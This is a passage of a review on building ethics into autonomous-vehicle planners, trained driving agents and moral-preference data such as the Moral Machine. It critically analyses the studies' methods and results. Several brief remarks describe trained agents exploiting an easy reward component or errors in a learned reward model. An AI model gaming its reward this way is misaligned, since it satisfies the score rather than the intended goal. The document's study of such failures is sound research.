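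Assessing risk and responsibility also takes time. On one core of a laptop processor, it added 1.6 milliseconds per trajectory to the 1.1 milliseconds that the standard planner needed. With 100 candidate trajectories, planning alone would take 270 milliseconds, but the car needs a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds. Geisslinger expects faster code and parallel processing to solve this, since the planner can assess each candidate separately. TUM (2023) announced that the team would test the software in street traffic with its research vehicle, EDGAR.

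### The dispute over the principles

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticized the planner in the journal that had published it. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, the objection is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

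Geisslinger and colleagues trace the worst-off principle to Rawls, who was writing about the basic institutions of a society and the people who fare worst under them over a lifetime. The planner applies it to two seconds of driving and to whoever could suffer the worst injury, even if that person is very unlikely to be hurt. Someone can therefore accept Rawls's argument about institutions and still reject this rule for traffic.

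The charge that the principles conflict is correct, but the Munich team considers conflict a reason to combine them. Geisslinger's dissertation gives three choices in which a single principle leads to option A, although many people would prefer option B:

| Option A | Option B | Principle that selects A |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, none to the other | A 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each | Total risk |
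| Certain harm of 1.0 to both | A 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, none to the other | Equality |
| Certain harm of 0.6 to one and 0.5 to the other | A 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each | Worst-off |

In each case, the other two principles favor option B, so a planner that combines all three can still choose it. This is a good argument against relying on any single principle, but it does not justify a particular set of weights. The choice of weights determines the outcome in cases like the cyclist and the truck, where neither option is absurd.

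Franziska Poszler, a co-author of the planner, accepts that ethical principles will conflict. Her *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024) lists three ways for people to resolve these conflicts: accept trade-offs, rank the principles or assign weights. Her later model relies partly on ranking, because it first excludes trajectories that exceed certain risk thresholds.

In Poszler's example, a car must hit an oncoming vehicle, the vehicle in front, a pedestrian or a wall. Hitting the pedestrian is safest for the car's passengers, with a risk of 0.18, but the pedestrian's risk is 0.72. Hitting the oncoming vehicle has the lowest total risk, with 0.25 for the car's passengers and 0.24 for the people in the other vehicle. A threshold of 0.3 per person would leave only that option. These figures are illustrations, and real thresholds would be far lower. Although someone still has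 to choose the threshold, it protects each person from a large risk that a weighted sum might accept for the benefit of others.

### Whose estimate of the risk counts

A different objection, from Tolksdorf and colleagues, is that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk using only its own car's information, but two people in the same encounter can face different risks. The severity can differ, since a crash between a car and a truck is worse for the people in the car. The uncertainty can differ too. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show that the gap is safe, but the other driver did not see the car coming.

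They say that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. This criticism is unfair on severity, because the planner's harm formula calculates a change in velocity of 19 mph for the cyclist in the earlier example and only 1 mph for the car. They are right about uncertainty, because the planner predicts where other people will go but does not account for how well those people can predict the car.

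Their own planner keeps two risks for each other road user o: the car's risk from o, estimated from the car's viewpoint, and o's risk from the car, estimated from o's viewpoint. It adds these up over a two-second horizon, with a discount for later moments, and averages them over the other road users. This gives three possible risk costs:

- The egoistic cost, J_e, counts only the car's risks.
- The altruistic cost, J_a, counts only the other road users' risks.
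- The collective cost is (J_e + J_a)/2.

The planner minimizes one of these costs together with a penalty for straying from its path and target speed. The collective cost is close to the Munich team's total-risk principle but uses a different estimate of the risk. It has no equality term, so how the risk is divided does not affect the cost.

To estimate another driver's risk, the car has to judge how predictable its movements are to that driver. Tolksdorf and colleagues assume that others expect the car to follow its planned trajectory, with some uncertainty. Models of this uncertainty are still at an early stage, so the researchers set it by hand to low, moderate or high.

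The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on a highway in the United States. Each scenario ran seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the altruistic and collective planners. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went before the approaching traffic, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped to let a vehicle pass. In one merge, the collective car sped up into a narrow gap when other road users were fairly certain about its movements, but slowed down and took a larger gap farther back when they were less certain.

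The collective planner reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent compared with the egoistic planner, and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. The average distance traveled stayed within 2 percent of the egoistic car's in all three groups of scenarios.

The altruistic planner had the highest total risk cost in the 2026 results. It put its own car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did, which is a practical reason against altruism. At T-junctions with high uncertainty, the altruistic car covered 46 meters on average, compared with 52 for the egoistic car, and was closer to the nearest vehicle, at 3.6 meters instead of 4.1. Perhaps it hesitated while the simulated traffic, which does not react to other cars, kept passing close by. Geisslinger had already left altruism out of the Munich planner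 for a philosophical reason: a rule chosen behind Rawls's veil of ignorance cannot single out the car's own passengers, even to their disadvantage.

The collective planner was built to minimize collective risk, so its good result on that measure is unsurprising. It is more informative that the car had to accept so little extra risk. But all of these figures are estimates by the planner's own risk model, and the study measured risk cost, distance and progress rather than injuries in crashes. The Munich test showed that lower estimated risk does not always mean less harm. About 80 percent of the scenarios were T-junctions, so the totals mostly describe one kind of encounter.

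The simulations only partly tested the argument about different viewpoints. The severity formula behaved so differently when applied from the other drivers' viewpoint that Tolksdorf and colleagues changed how it used speed to keep the comparison fair. They expect a better model of severity to make the differences between viewpoints larger. They also set the same uncertainty by hand for every other road user in a scenario, so no run included one driver who could see the car and another who could not.

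Their approach brings a new danger because the car drives more assertively when it calculates that others can predict its movements. If that calculation is wrong, the car may push into a narrow gap in front of someone who has not noticed it. Nashed and colleagues' merging car had a similar weakness when its model of other drivers was uninformative.

The study also casts doubt on the Munich figures. Both teams predicted traffic with the same neural network, Wale-Net. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident about the first moments of a prediction. Overconfident predictions distort the collision probability, which every principle except protection of the worst-off depends on. Whenever a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration, Tolksdorf and colleagues replaced it with one from a simple model in which the vehicle keeps its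 speed and rate of turn.

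## A trained driving agent with a limit on the risk it causes

The Munich planner calculates the risk of every candidate trajectory while the car is moving, which took too long on one core of a laptop. A trained agent can do most of this calculation before the car drives. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained an agent called EthicAR at the Technical University of Dresden, using the Munich team's formulas for harm and for distributing risk. The agent uses these formulas only during training. Afterwards, its neural network turns the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly into a driving decision.

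### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned rewards. This method doesn't need the table of transition probabilities that Svegliato and colleagues' linear program requires. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 studies that used the driving simulator CARLA. More than 80 percent of them used methods that learn from experience without modeling how traffic will respond.

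The two main parts of EthicAR's method are an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the total reward to come. After each step, the critic corrects its predictions based on what happened, and the actor shifts toward actions the critic rates highly. The actor chooses how far ahead to plan (up to two seconds), how far to move sideways and what speed to reach. Conventional software then draws a smooth path and steers along it. The network receives data on the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, and has a memory of recent moments. Li and Okhrin assume that perception is accurate.

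The reward gives points for progress and for staying near a desired speed, and subtracts points for jerky driving. Arriving adds 25 points, hitting a vehicle subtracts 10, and leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist subtracts 15. The "standard" agent learns from this reward alone. At the desired speed, the car earns at least 0.7 points every tenth of a second, so a drive that hits a pedestrian after three seconds scores higher than staying parked. Knox and colleagues found the same flaw in most of the driving rewards they scored. The agent still has a reason to avoid the collision, because a collision ends the drive and the chance to earn more points.

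### A penalty that adjusts itself

In the constrained version, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to solve this problem:

maximize J(π) over all policies π, subject to D(π) ≤ η

J(π) is the expected total reward, η is the limit, and D(π) is the expected total cost, with later costs discounted:

D(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The ethical agent's cost C gives equal weight to total risk, equality and protection of the worst-off, while the selfish agent's C includes only the risk to its own car.

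The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty of variable size:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J(π) − λ (D(π) − η) ]

The multiplier λ is the number of points the agent loses per unit of cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training alternates between improving the policy and updating λ, which tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and fall otherwise.

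Suppose the limit on the risk score is 0.6. Passing a cyclist closely earns 10 points and has a risk score of 1.0, while staying behind earns 8 points and has a risk score of 0.2. When λ is zero, the car passes. Its risk score is over the limit, so λ rises, and once λ exceeds 2.5 the car does better by staying behind.

But staying behind has a lower cost than the limit allows, so the multiplier λ falls until the car starts passing again. The best policy within the limit passes closely half the time, for an average cost of exactly 0.6. In practice, training can swing back and forth. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports such swings in two multiplier-based driving agents and attributes them to a fast-growing multiplier that magnified every change to the policy. The study used only one random seed per agent and was promoting a rival method,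 but its explanation is plausible.

### Replaying the dangerous moments

Li and Okhrin noticed that the cost was close to zero at most moments of training, with occasional spikes. An agent like theirs stores past moments and learns from random batches of them. If one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, a batch of 256 has less than a one in four chance of including a dangerous moment, so the agent learns little about danger.

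EthicAR therefore replays some moments more often than others. The priority of moment i is

pᵢ = ω_r |δ_r,i| + ω_c |δ_c,i|

where δ_r,i and δ_c,i are the errors in the agent's predictions of reward and cost. The weights ω_r and ω_c shift toward whichever error is larger, which can receive up to five-sixths of the weight. An unexpected near miss keeps coming back until the agent has learned to predict it. To keep the agent from concluding that near misses are common, the method reduces the influence of each moment in proportion to how often it is likely to come up.

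With a cost limit of 1.0, all the agents ended training with similar rewards, but only the full EthicAR agent met the limit, while the versions without prioritized replay or without memory exceeded it. Training may therefore produce an agent that violates its constraint, whereas solving the linear program either gives a policy that meets the constraint or shows that no policy can.

### Results on 75 new scenarios

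The agents trained on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of traffic in six American cities, then drove in 75 scenarios they had not encountered. The table shows the mean and spread of the risk. The constrained agents had a cost limit of 0.6.

| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Ethical penalty in the reward | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
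| Selfish constraint | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Ethical constraint | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |
| Ethical constraint, no prioritized replay | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.049 ± 0.020 |
| Ethical constraint, no memory | 0.213 ± 0.193 | 0.046 ± 0.023 |

These figures are useful for comparing agents but are not realistic chances of injury. If the car's planned outline overlaps another road user's predicted one, the formula converts the distance between them into a probability, which is still 61 percent when that distance is one standard deviation. If the outlines do not overlap, the formula sets the risk to zero, even if the car may be passing within inches of a cyclist.

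The spreads are large. The ethical agent's spread in risk to others exceeds its mean, which suggests that most scenarios involved little risk and a few involved a lot. If the spreads are standard deviations over the 75 scenarios, the ethical agent's lead is about 15 standard errors over the standard agent and about 2.4 over the selfish agent. The first difference is convincing, but the second is less so because this calculation ignores differences between training runs, and the selfish agent's results look erratic. As the limit loosened from 0.6 to 0.75 to 1.0, the selfish agent's risk to others went from 0.099 to 0.157 to 0.119, while the ethical agent's rose steadily from 0.071 to 0.088 to 0.099.

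A limit of 0.6 is also probably stricter for the ethical agent than for the selfish one. The ethical cost includes the worst-off term, which measures harm instead of risk and so tends to be much larger. Part of the ethical agent's advantage may therefore come from the stricter limit rather than from concern for others.

### Why ethical training also protected the car

At a limit of 0.6, the ethical agent put its own car at less risk than the selfish agent did, even though the selfish agent's training counted only the risk to its own car. Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving benefits the car as well as other people. A simpler explanation is that both parties to a possible collision face the same probability of it happening, so any policy that makes collisions less likely protects both.

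The interests of the car and other road users conflict when the car has to choose whom to endanger, or when a crash would hurt only one side. Hitting a cyclist barely changes a car's velocity, so it adds almost nothing to the selfish cost. The results do not show how often this mattered, because they combine all other road users into one average. The benefit to the car also disappeared at a limit of 1.0, where the ethical agent's own risk was 0.031 and the selfish agent's was 0.025, the lowest of any agent.

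### Behind a cyclist

Li and Okhrin examined four scenarios in detail. In one, the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. At first, the car and cyclist would collide in 3.2 seconds if neither changed course. The standard agent steers to one side until their paths no longer cross, then immediately tries to overtake, leaving an uncomfortably small gap. The constrained agents without prioritized replay or memory attempt similar maneuvers. The full EthicAR agent stays behind, and its highest risk to others is about 0.1 until the end of the scenario.

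In another scenario, the car has the right of way and a cyclist is riding beside it when a vehicle turns right into its path. The standard agent and the agent without prioritized replay both hit the turning vehicle. EthicAR moves slightly left to give the cyclist room and lets the vehicle in.

The cost function treats all road users alike, so EthicAR learned this caution around cyclists without any extra weight for them. But four chosen scenarios do not establish how often the agent behaves this way. A broader measure is the number of moments when a collision was less than two seconds away and the risk to others was above 0.25. With a limit of 0.6, the ethical agent had only three isolated moments of this kind, and the standard agent had the most.

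The November 2025 revision of the paper, retitled *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, adds a second benchmark and reports results over five random seeds. Conflicts were 25 to 45 percent less frequent at matched rates of task success, and comfort measures stayed within 5 percent. These results are better evidence that the benefit does not depend on one lucky training run, and they suggest that limiting risk does little harm to driving performance.

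### Constraint or penalty

The agent with the ethical constraint caused less than half as much risk to others as the agent with the ethical penalty (0.071 compared with 0.158). But with either prioritized replay or memory removed, the constrained agent did slightly worse than the penalty agent. Li and Okhrin do not mention prioritized replay in their description of the penalty agent, and they report only one penalty weight. Their experiment therefore supports the combination of constraint, prioritized replay and memory, but not the constraint by itself.

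The ethical cost also helped only in the full version of the agent. Li and Okhrin tested the two reduced versions at three limits each, with both the ethical and the selfish cost. In five of these six comparisons, the selfish agent put others at less risk than the ethical one, though the differences were small compared with the spread in the results.

A fairer comparison would try many penalties and many limits. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tried five penalty weights and four limits on the average number of violations in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent can score points by killing harmless creatures. Both methods produced the same trade-off between average score and average violations. They attribute this to both averages being linear in the occupancy measures, the same counts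 that Svegliato and colleagues' linear program uses, so a well-chosen penalty can do as well on average as a constraint. The practical advantage of a constraint is that the designer states the limit instead of searching for the penalty weight that produces it.

That advantage is smaller for EthicAR than for a rule such as "at most one violation per trip". Its limit applies to a discounted sum of risks, differences between risks, and possible harms, so an outsider cannot easily judge whether a limit of 0.6 is acceptable.

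### Why a limit on the average is not enough

A limit of 0.6 on the average cost allows 990 drives with a cost of 0.5 and ten with a cost of 10. The people endangered in those ten drives gain nothing from the low cost of the other 990. Svegliato and colleagues' tolerance has the same weakness, since it also limits an expected total.

Singh and colleagues compared this kind of limit, which applies to the average, with a budget for each episode, meaning each run of the game. Their per-episode agent keeps track of its violations, and its score stops counting once it exceeds the budget. With a budget of one killing, it went over in 0.4 percent of about 2,400 episodes. An agent with a limit on its average and nearly the same score killed more than one creature in 1.3 percent of episodes, and a penalty agent with a slightly higher score did so in 13.8 percent. In a second task, which limited cutting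 down trees, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10 percent of episodes, while an agent with a limit on its average and a similar score did in 55 percent. The per-episode budget did not lower the average score, so judging each drive separately need not make a car slower, although this was tested in the game Craftax and not in driving.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two other methods, which apply the limit at each moment. One gives every state its own multiplier, so that safe moments cannot make up for a dangerous one. The other, a "safety layer", replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that is safe according to its cost estimate, much as an ethical governor would. Both depend on cost estimates learned from earlier experience, which may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

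Unfamiliar situations are a problem for any trained policy. EthicAR did not always meet its risk limit, and when it did, it did so only on average over situations like its 1,300 training scenarios. A network will still produce an action for a snow-covered street or a crowd leaving a stadium, but nothing in its training limits the risk there. The Munich planner would at least estimate the risk of an action before taking it. EthicAR does not estimate risk on the road, so it cannot reject an action as too dangerous.

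In Moor's terms, this makes the finished agent closer to an implicit ethical agent than to an explicit one. The moral requirement is easy to find in the training program, but in the trained network it is spread over all the connections. A designer who wants to change the limit has to retrain the agent.

### Moral limits on end-to-end driving models

End-to-end models combine perception, prediction and planning in one network, which turns camera images directly into a trajectory or into steering and throttle commands. They therefore lack the list of road users that EthicAR receives. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training process, in which the model first imitates expert drivers and developers then refine it, often with reinforcement learning.

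At that second stage, the reward usually combines safety and rule-following with progress and comfort. Yang and colleagues note that developers usually set the weights by hand and that the model can raise the combined score by exploiting an easy component. The objections to a single sum in a route planner therefore apply here too. Yang and colleagues suggest separate constraints for safety, progress and comfort as future work, so the constraint is still mostly a proposal.

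A developer can also check a model's output after training. The model can generate several trajectories and a separate program can pick the best, but this fails if all of them are bad, and a moving car has little time for it. The SafeAuto system turns traffic rules into formal constraints and checks predicted actions against them, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests whether a model responds to moral reasons. It gives a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, a scene such as a cyclist on a road where passing is prohibited. It then compares the decisions the model makes with and without a list of human reasons, such as safety, legality and efficiency, and measures how well those decisions agree with experts' judgments.

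A recent example of rules in the reward comes from Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. Their model receives a camera image, the car's speed and other data, and a navigation instruction, and it chooses throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated driver in CARLA. The second stage used three checks based on the UK Highway Code, covering speed, following distance and priority for pedestrians and cyclists:

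1. The model proposes four actions for the same scene.
2. A simple motion model predicts where each action would take the car.
3. A rule engine gives each action +1 for every applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for every one it breaks.
4. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for rules satisfied, minus the squared difference from the expert's action.
5. Training makes the actions that scored above the group's average more likely.

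In the best version, the share of checks passed rose from 92.9 to 97.6 percent after the second stage. The most important change, which isn't visible in the overall figure, was on the priority check. The model failed this check every time it applied before the second stage, and never failed it in the test afterward. On icy roads, the share of time it drove at a suitable speed rose from 43.6 to 100 percent. Following distance barely improved, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1.

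The failures before the second stage show a weakness of imitation, since a model that copies a driver also copies the driver's bad habits. The rules corrected most of these failures, but they are one part of a sum, so an action that breaks a rule can still be chosen if it is close enough to what the expert did.

Dagda and colleagues also trained versions with one rule left out, and concluded that each rule mainly teaches the behavior it covers. Their figures only partly support this. Priority violations rose from 0 to 6.1 percent without the priority rule, but they also rose to 5.4 percent without the speed rule and 4.4 percent without the distance rule.

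The test used about 3,600 recorded images, so the model's driving decisions never affected what it saw next. The car passed the priority check if it started slowing down, even if it would not have stopped in time. The same vision-language model described the scenes to the rule engine in both training and testing. If the vision-language model missed a pedestrian, the priority rule did not apply and the test recorded no violation.

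## Learning the moral rule from people's judgements

Dagda and colleagues took their rules from the Highway Code, and Svegliato and colleagues wrote their own. A designer could instead ask the public. The exemplary trajectories in the simulated city let a car copy what good drivers do, but most research on public opinion records what people say a car should do, usually in a crash where somebody must die.

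### The social dilemma

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

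Participants were less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated their likelihood of buying on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to minimize deaths, and 50 for a car that would protect them even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without a regulation requiring the sacrifice and 21 with one.

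Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else's car to minimize deaths but want their own to protect them. They warn that a law requiring sacrifice could lead to more deaths if it delays the adoption of cars that prevent ordinary crashes. They base this warning on what people said in 2015 about cars they could not yet buy, and they note that opinion may change. They also asked about owning a car, and people may feel differently about a short robotaxi ride.

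The gap may also depend on whose position people imagine. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier experiment in which people who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's. Even so, most people who took the passenger's perspective favored sacrificing the passenger.

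*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports a virtual-reality study in which 189 people steered a simulated car. When one lane held one person and the other held two, only seven drivers hit the two. When drivers could instead go off a cliff, about half consistently did so to save even one person. They seem more willing to sacrifice themselves than the survey respondents were, but they faced no real danger, and some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone.

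### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors: species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

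For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The difference for age was 49 percentage points, so people spared the younger group about three times in four.

The strength of these preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries: a Western one (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern one (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern one (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. People in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters, so a car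 trained on local answers in those countries could learn the same bias.

The website's visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. A bigger problem is that the website never let them say a trait should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about one trait at a time and gave some participants a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of the participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when it was an option.

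In a published reply, the Moral Machine team objected that the equal-treatment option did not mention killing, while the other two options did. Bigman and Gray had also tested a version in which all three mentioned it. In that version, 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender, although support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. The team also had data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter. These data confirmed the preference for the young but not the one for high-status characters, whom visitors wanted the car to treat like anyone else.

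Forced choices revealed a status bias that people rejected when asked directly. Answers about age depended on how the question was asked. Visitors' slider settings favored the young, but about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the final settings. A designer who trained a car on the forced choices alone would build in both the status bias and the preference for the young.

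### Letting models of voters decide

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned Moral Machine answers into a decision procedure. From about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million people, they learned how much weight each voter gave to features such as age and number of victims, then combined these weights into one model. In a dilemma, the car would pick the option that scored highest under this model. They proved that, under their assumptions, all the common voting rules would accept that option. The car would use the procedure only if it could not technically avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

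The method averages the voters' weights. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) showed that this gives minorities less than their proportional share of influence. It modeled two groups, each with members who all agree, and treated each group's weights as an arrow in a space of features. When the two arrows are at right angles, a minority of 30 percent wins about 26 percent of the cases on which the groups disagree. When the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the same minority wins only about 13 percent.

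People can also misreport their views. The majority can exaggerate its weights until the average matches what it really wants, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues found that the majority wins every dispute once neither group wants to change its report. Following one randomly chosen person would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but few people would accept a car whose moral rule was chosen that way.

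### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A newer method trains a neural network called a reward model, which gives each possible action a score. Raters see two outcomes, A and B, and pick the better one. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores R(A) and R(B) into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss over all the rated pairs:

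loss = −[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

Here y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. If the model gives A a 73 percent chance, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B, so the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. Reinforcement learning then trains the driving agent to choose actions with high scores.

The scores reflect how consistently raters prefer one outcome, not how much better it is. Discussing a study of kidney patients, Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, that does not mean the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. The network also has to estimate scores for situations that nobody rated, and an agent that seeks high scores can exploit errors in those estimates.

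### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model to train a component designed to override the driving software when braking cannot prevent a collision. The component chooses whether the car keeps course, swerves left or swerves right. So far its only inputs have been lists of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each path.

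The team wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. A codebook of rules determined which action would minimize casualties in each scenario. That action was keeping course in 60, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. Separately, two raters from a college population, with no training in ethics, compared pairs of outcomes. A reward model trained on their choices supplied 70 percent of the agent's reward, and a hand-written safety score supplied the rest. For comparison, another agent was trained without the raters, using a reward the team designed itself ("direct supervision").

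| Way of choosing | Agreement with casualty minimization |
|---|---|
| Always keep course | 30% |
| Always swerve left | 50% |
| Agent trained on preferences | 42.5% (17 of the 40 test scenarios) |
| Agent under direct supervision | 90.3% at its peak |

The first two rows are calculated from all 200 scenarios. The last two are not strictly comparable, because one is a test result at the end of training and the other is the best result during a training run. A score of 90.3 percent is also not possible on 40 scenarios. Still, the difference between the two results is too large to come only from how they were measured.

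Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the agent faithfully learned what people value. They say the raters rewarded self-sacrifice, so in about half of the scenarios the agent sacrificed the car's occupants instead of minimizing casualties. They concede that two raters cannot represent people in general, but there are also reasons to doubt that the agent learned even these two raters' values.

The agent never swerved left in the 200 scenarios. An agent that had learned self-sacrifice should swerve left whenever doing so would spare others at its passengers' expense. The researchers also suggest that the raters disliked active intervention. That could explain why the agent would keep course, but not why it would swerve right and never left.

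The scoring is another problem for their account. The codebook's correct answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, and passengers do not count. Sacrificing the passengers to spare every pedestrian would therefore match the correct answer or tie with it, so a tendency toward self-sacrifice should have raised the agent's score.

A failure of the reward model would explain these results more simply. During training, the learned reward leveled off while the agent's true performance kept falling. In a graph caption, the team attributes this to the reward model overfitting noise in the preferences, but in the main text they deny that the behavior is an artifact of model failure. The agent learned the task under direct supervision, so the fault lies somewhere in the preference training, but it could be in the raters' judgements, the reward model, or both.

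Two checks would help tell them apart. The team could test whether the reward model predicts the raters' choices on pairs left out of its training. It could also mirror every scenario left to right. An agent that follows the raters' values should then swerve the opposite way.

### The "Kantian" condition

Mbrice and colleagues also trained a "Kantian" agent, for which the correct answer was to keep course in all 200 scenarios. The agent learned this reliably, but a program that kept course without reading the scenarios would also score 100 percent. The researchers accept that the result is not evidence of Kantian reasoning and treat it as a check that the training software works, though it is a weak check even of that for the same reason.

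The rule also does not represent Kant's ethics, which forbids using people merely as a means. A car that swerves into an empty lane to avoid a pedestrian uses nobody, yet the rule requires it to drive on. The team's formula for a Kantian penalty, which they left off by default, penalizes a swerve only if the car hits someone. So the abstract's claim of an "asymmetry" in how easily the two theories can be learned rests on comparing a real decision problem with one whose answer is always the same.

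### Language models on driving dilemmas

Some driving models build on language models, which have learned many human opinions from text. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) presented up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios to 75 configurations of language models with 0.27 billion to about 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The study summarized each model's preferences as one number for each of the nine factors and measured how far these numbers were from the human averages.

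Larger models were closer to the human averages. Size alone explained half of the variation between models. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21 percent, so halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and reasoning made more difference for small models. In Takemoto's fitted equation, it reduces the distance by about 30 percent at 1 billion parameters and 9 percent at 100 billion.

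Takemoto describes this trend as more reliable moral judgment, but the study measured only how closely the models' choices matched those of Moral Machine visitors, most of them from Western countries. A model that ignored social status would be farther from the human average than one that slightly favored executives over homeless people, even though visitors favored equal treatment when they used sliders to state their preferences.

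The answers may not reflect stable preferences either. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated an earlier study by Takemoto with the two options labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". One small model's apparent preferences almost completely reversed. The original scenarios were also unbalanced. For example, the choice that spared pets appeared as Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2, so a model that always answered "Case 1" seemed to prefer pets.

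With balanced scenarios, the largest model Oh and Demberg tested for consistency, which had 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a question only 12.6 percent of the time. It was most consistent about saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. These models are now old, and larger ones did better. But if small models answer partly at random, some of Takemoto's trend may come from larger models following the question more reliably, rather than from a change in their values. Takemoto expects the trend to hold with different prompts but gave every model the same prompts.

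### Majority preference as moral authority

One argument for following the majority is that no alternative has everyone's agreement. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that society cannot wait for ethicists to agree on principles, and that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes. Awad and colleagues add that even a solution ethicists agreed on would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars.

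The Condorcet jury theorem gives a mathematical basis for the hope that mistakes cancel out. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. Adding people therefore removes random mistakes but makes the majority more likely to repeat shared ones, such as a common prejudice against the old.

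Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that no test can show whether a disputed moral judgment is right in the way a biopsy can show whether a dermatologist was right about a mole. *Justifiability and AI* similarly argues that what most people believe cannot settle which principle is right.

Schuster and Kilov also reject the idea that public preferences have political authority, as an election result does even when the majority is wrong. Voters in a referendum can debate a stated policy and know what their vote supports, but a Moral Machine visitor who saves a doctor has not voted for cars that rank people by occupation, and cannot tell how that choice will affect the final model. The same applies to raters who train a reward model.

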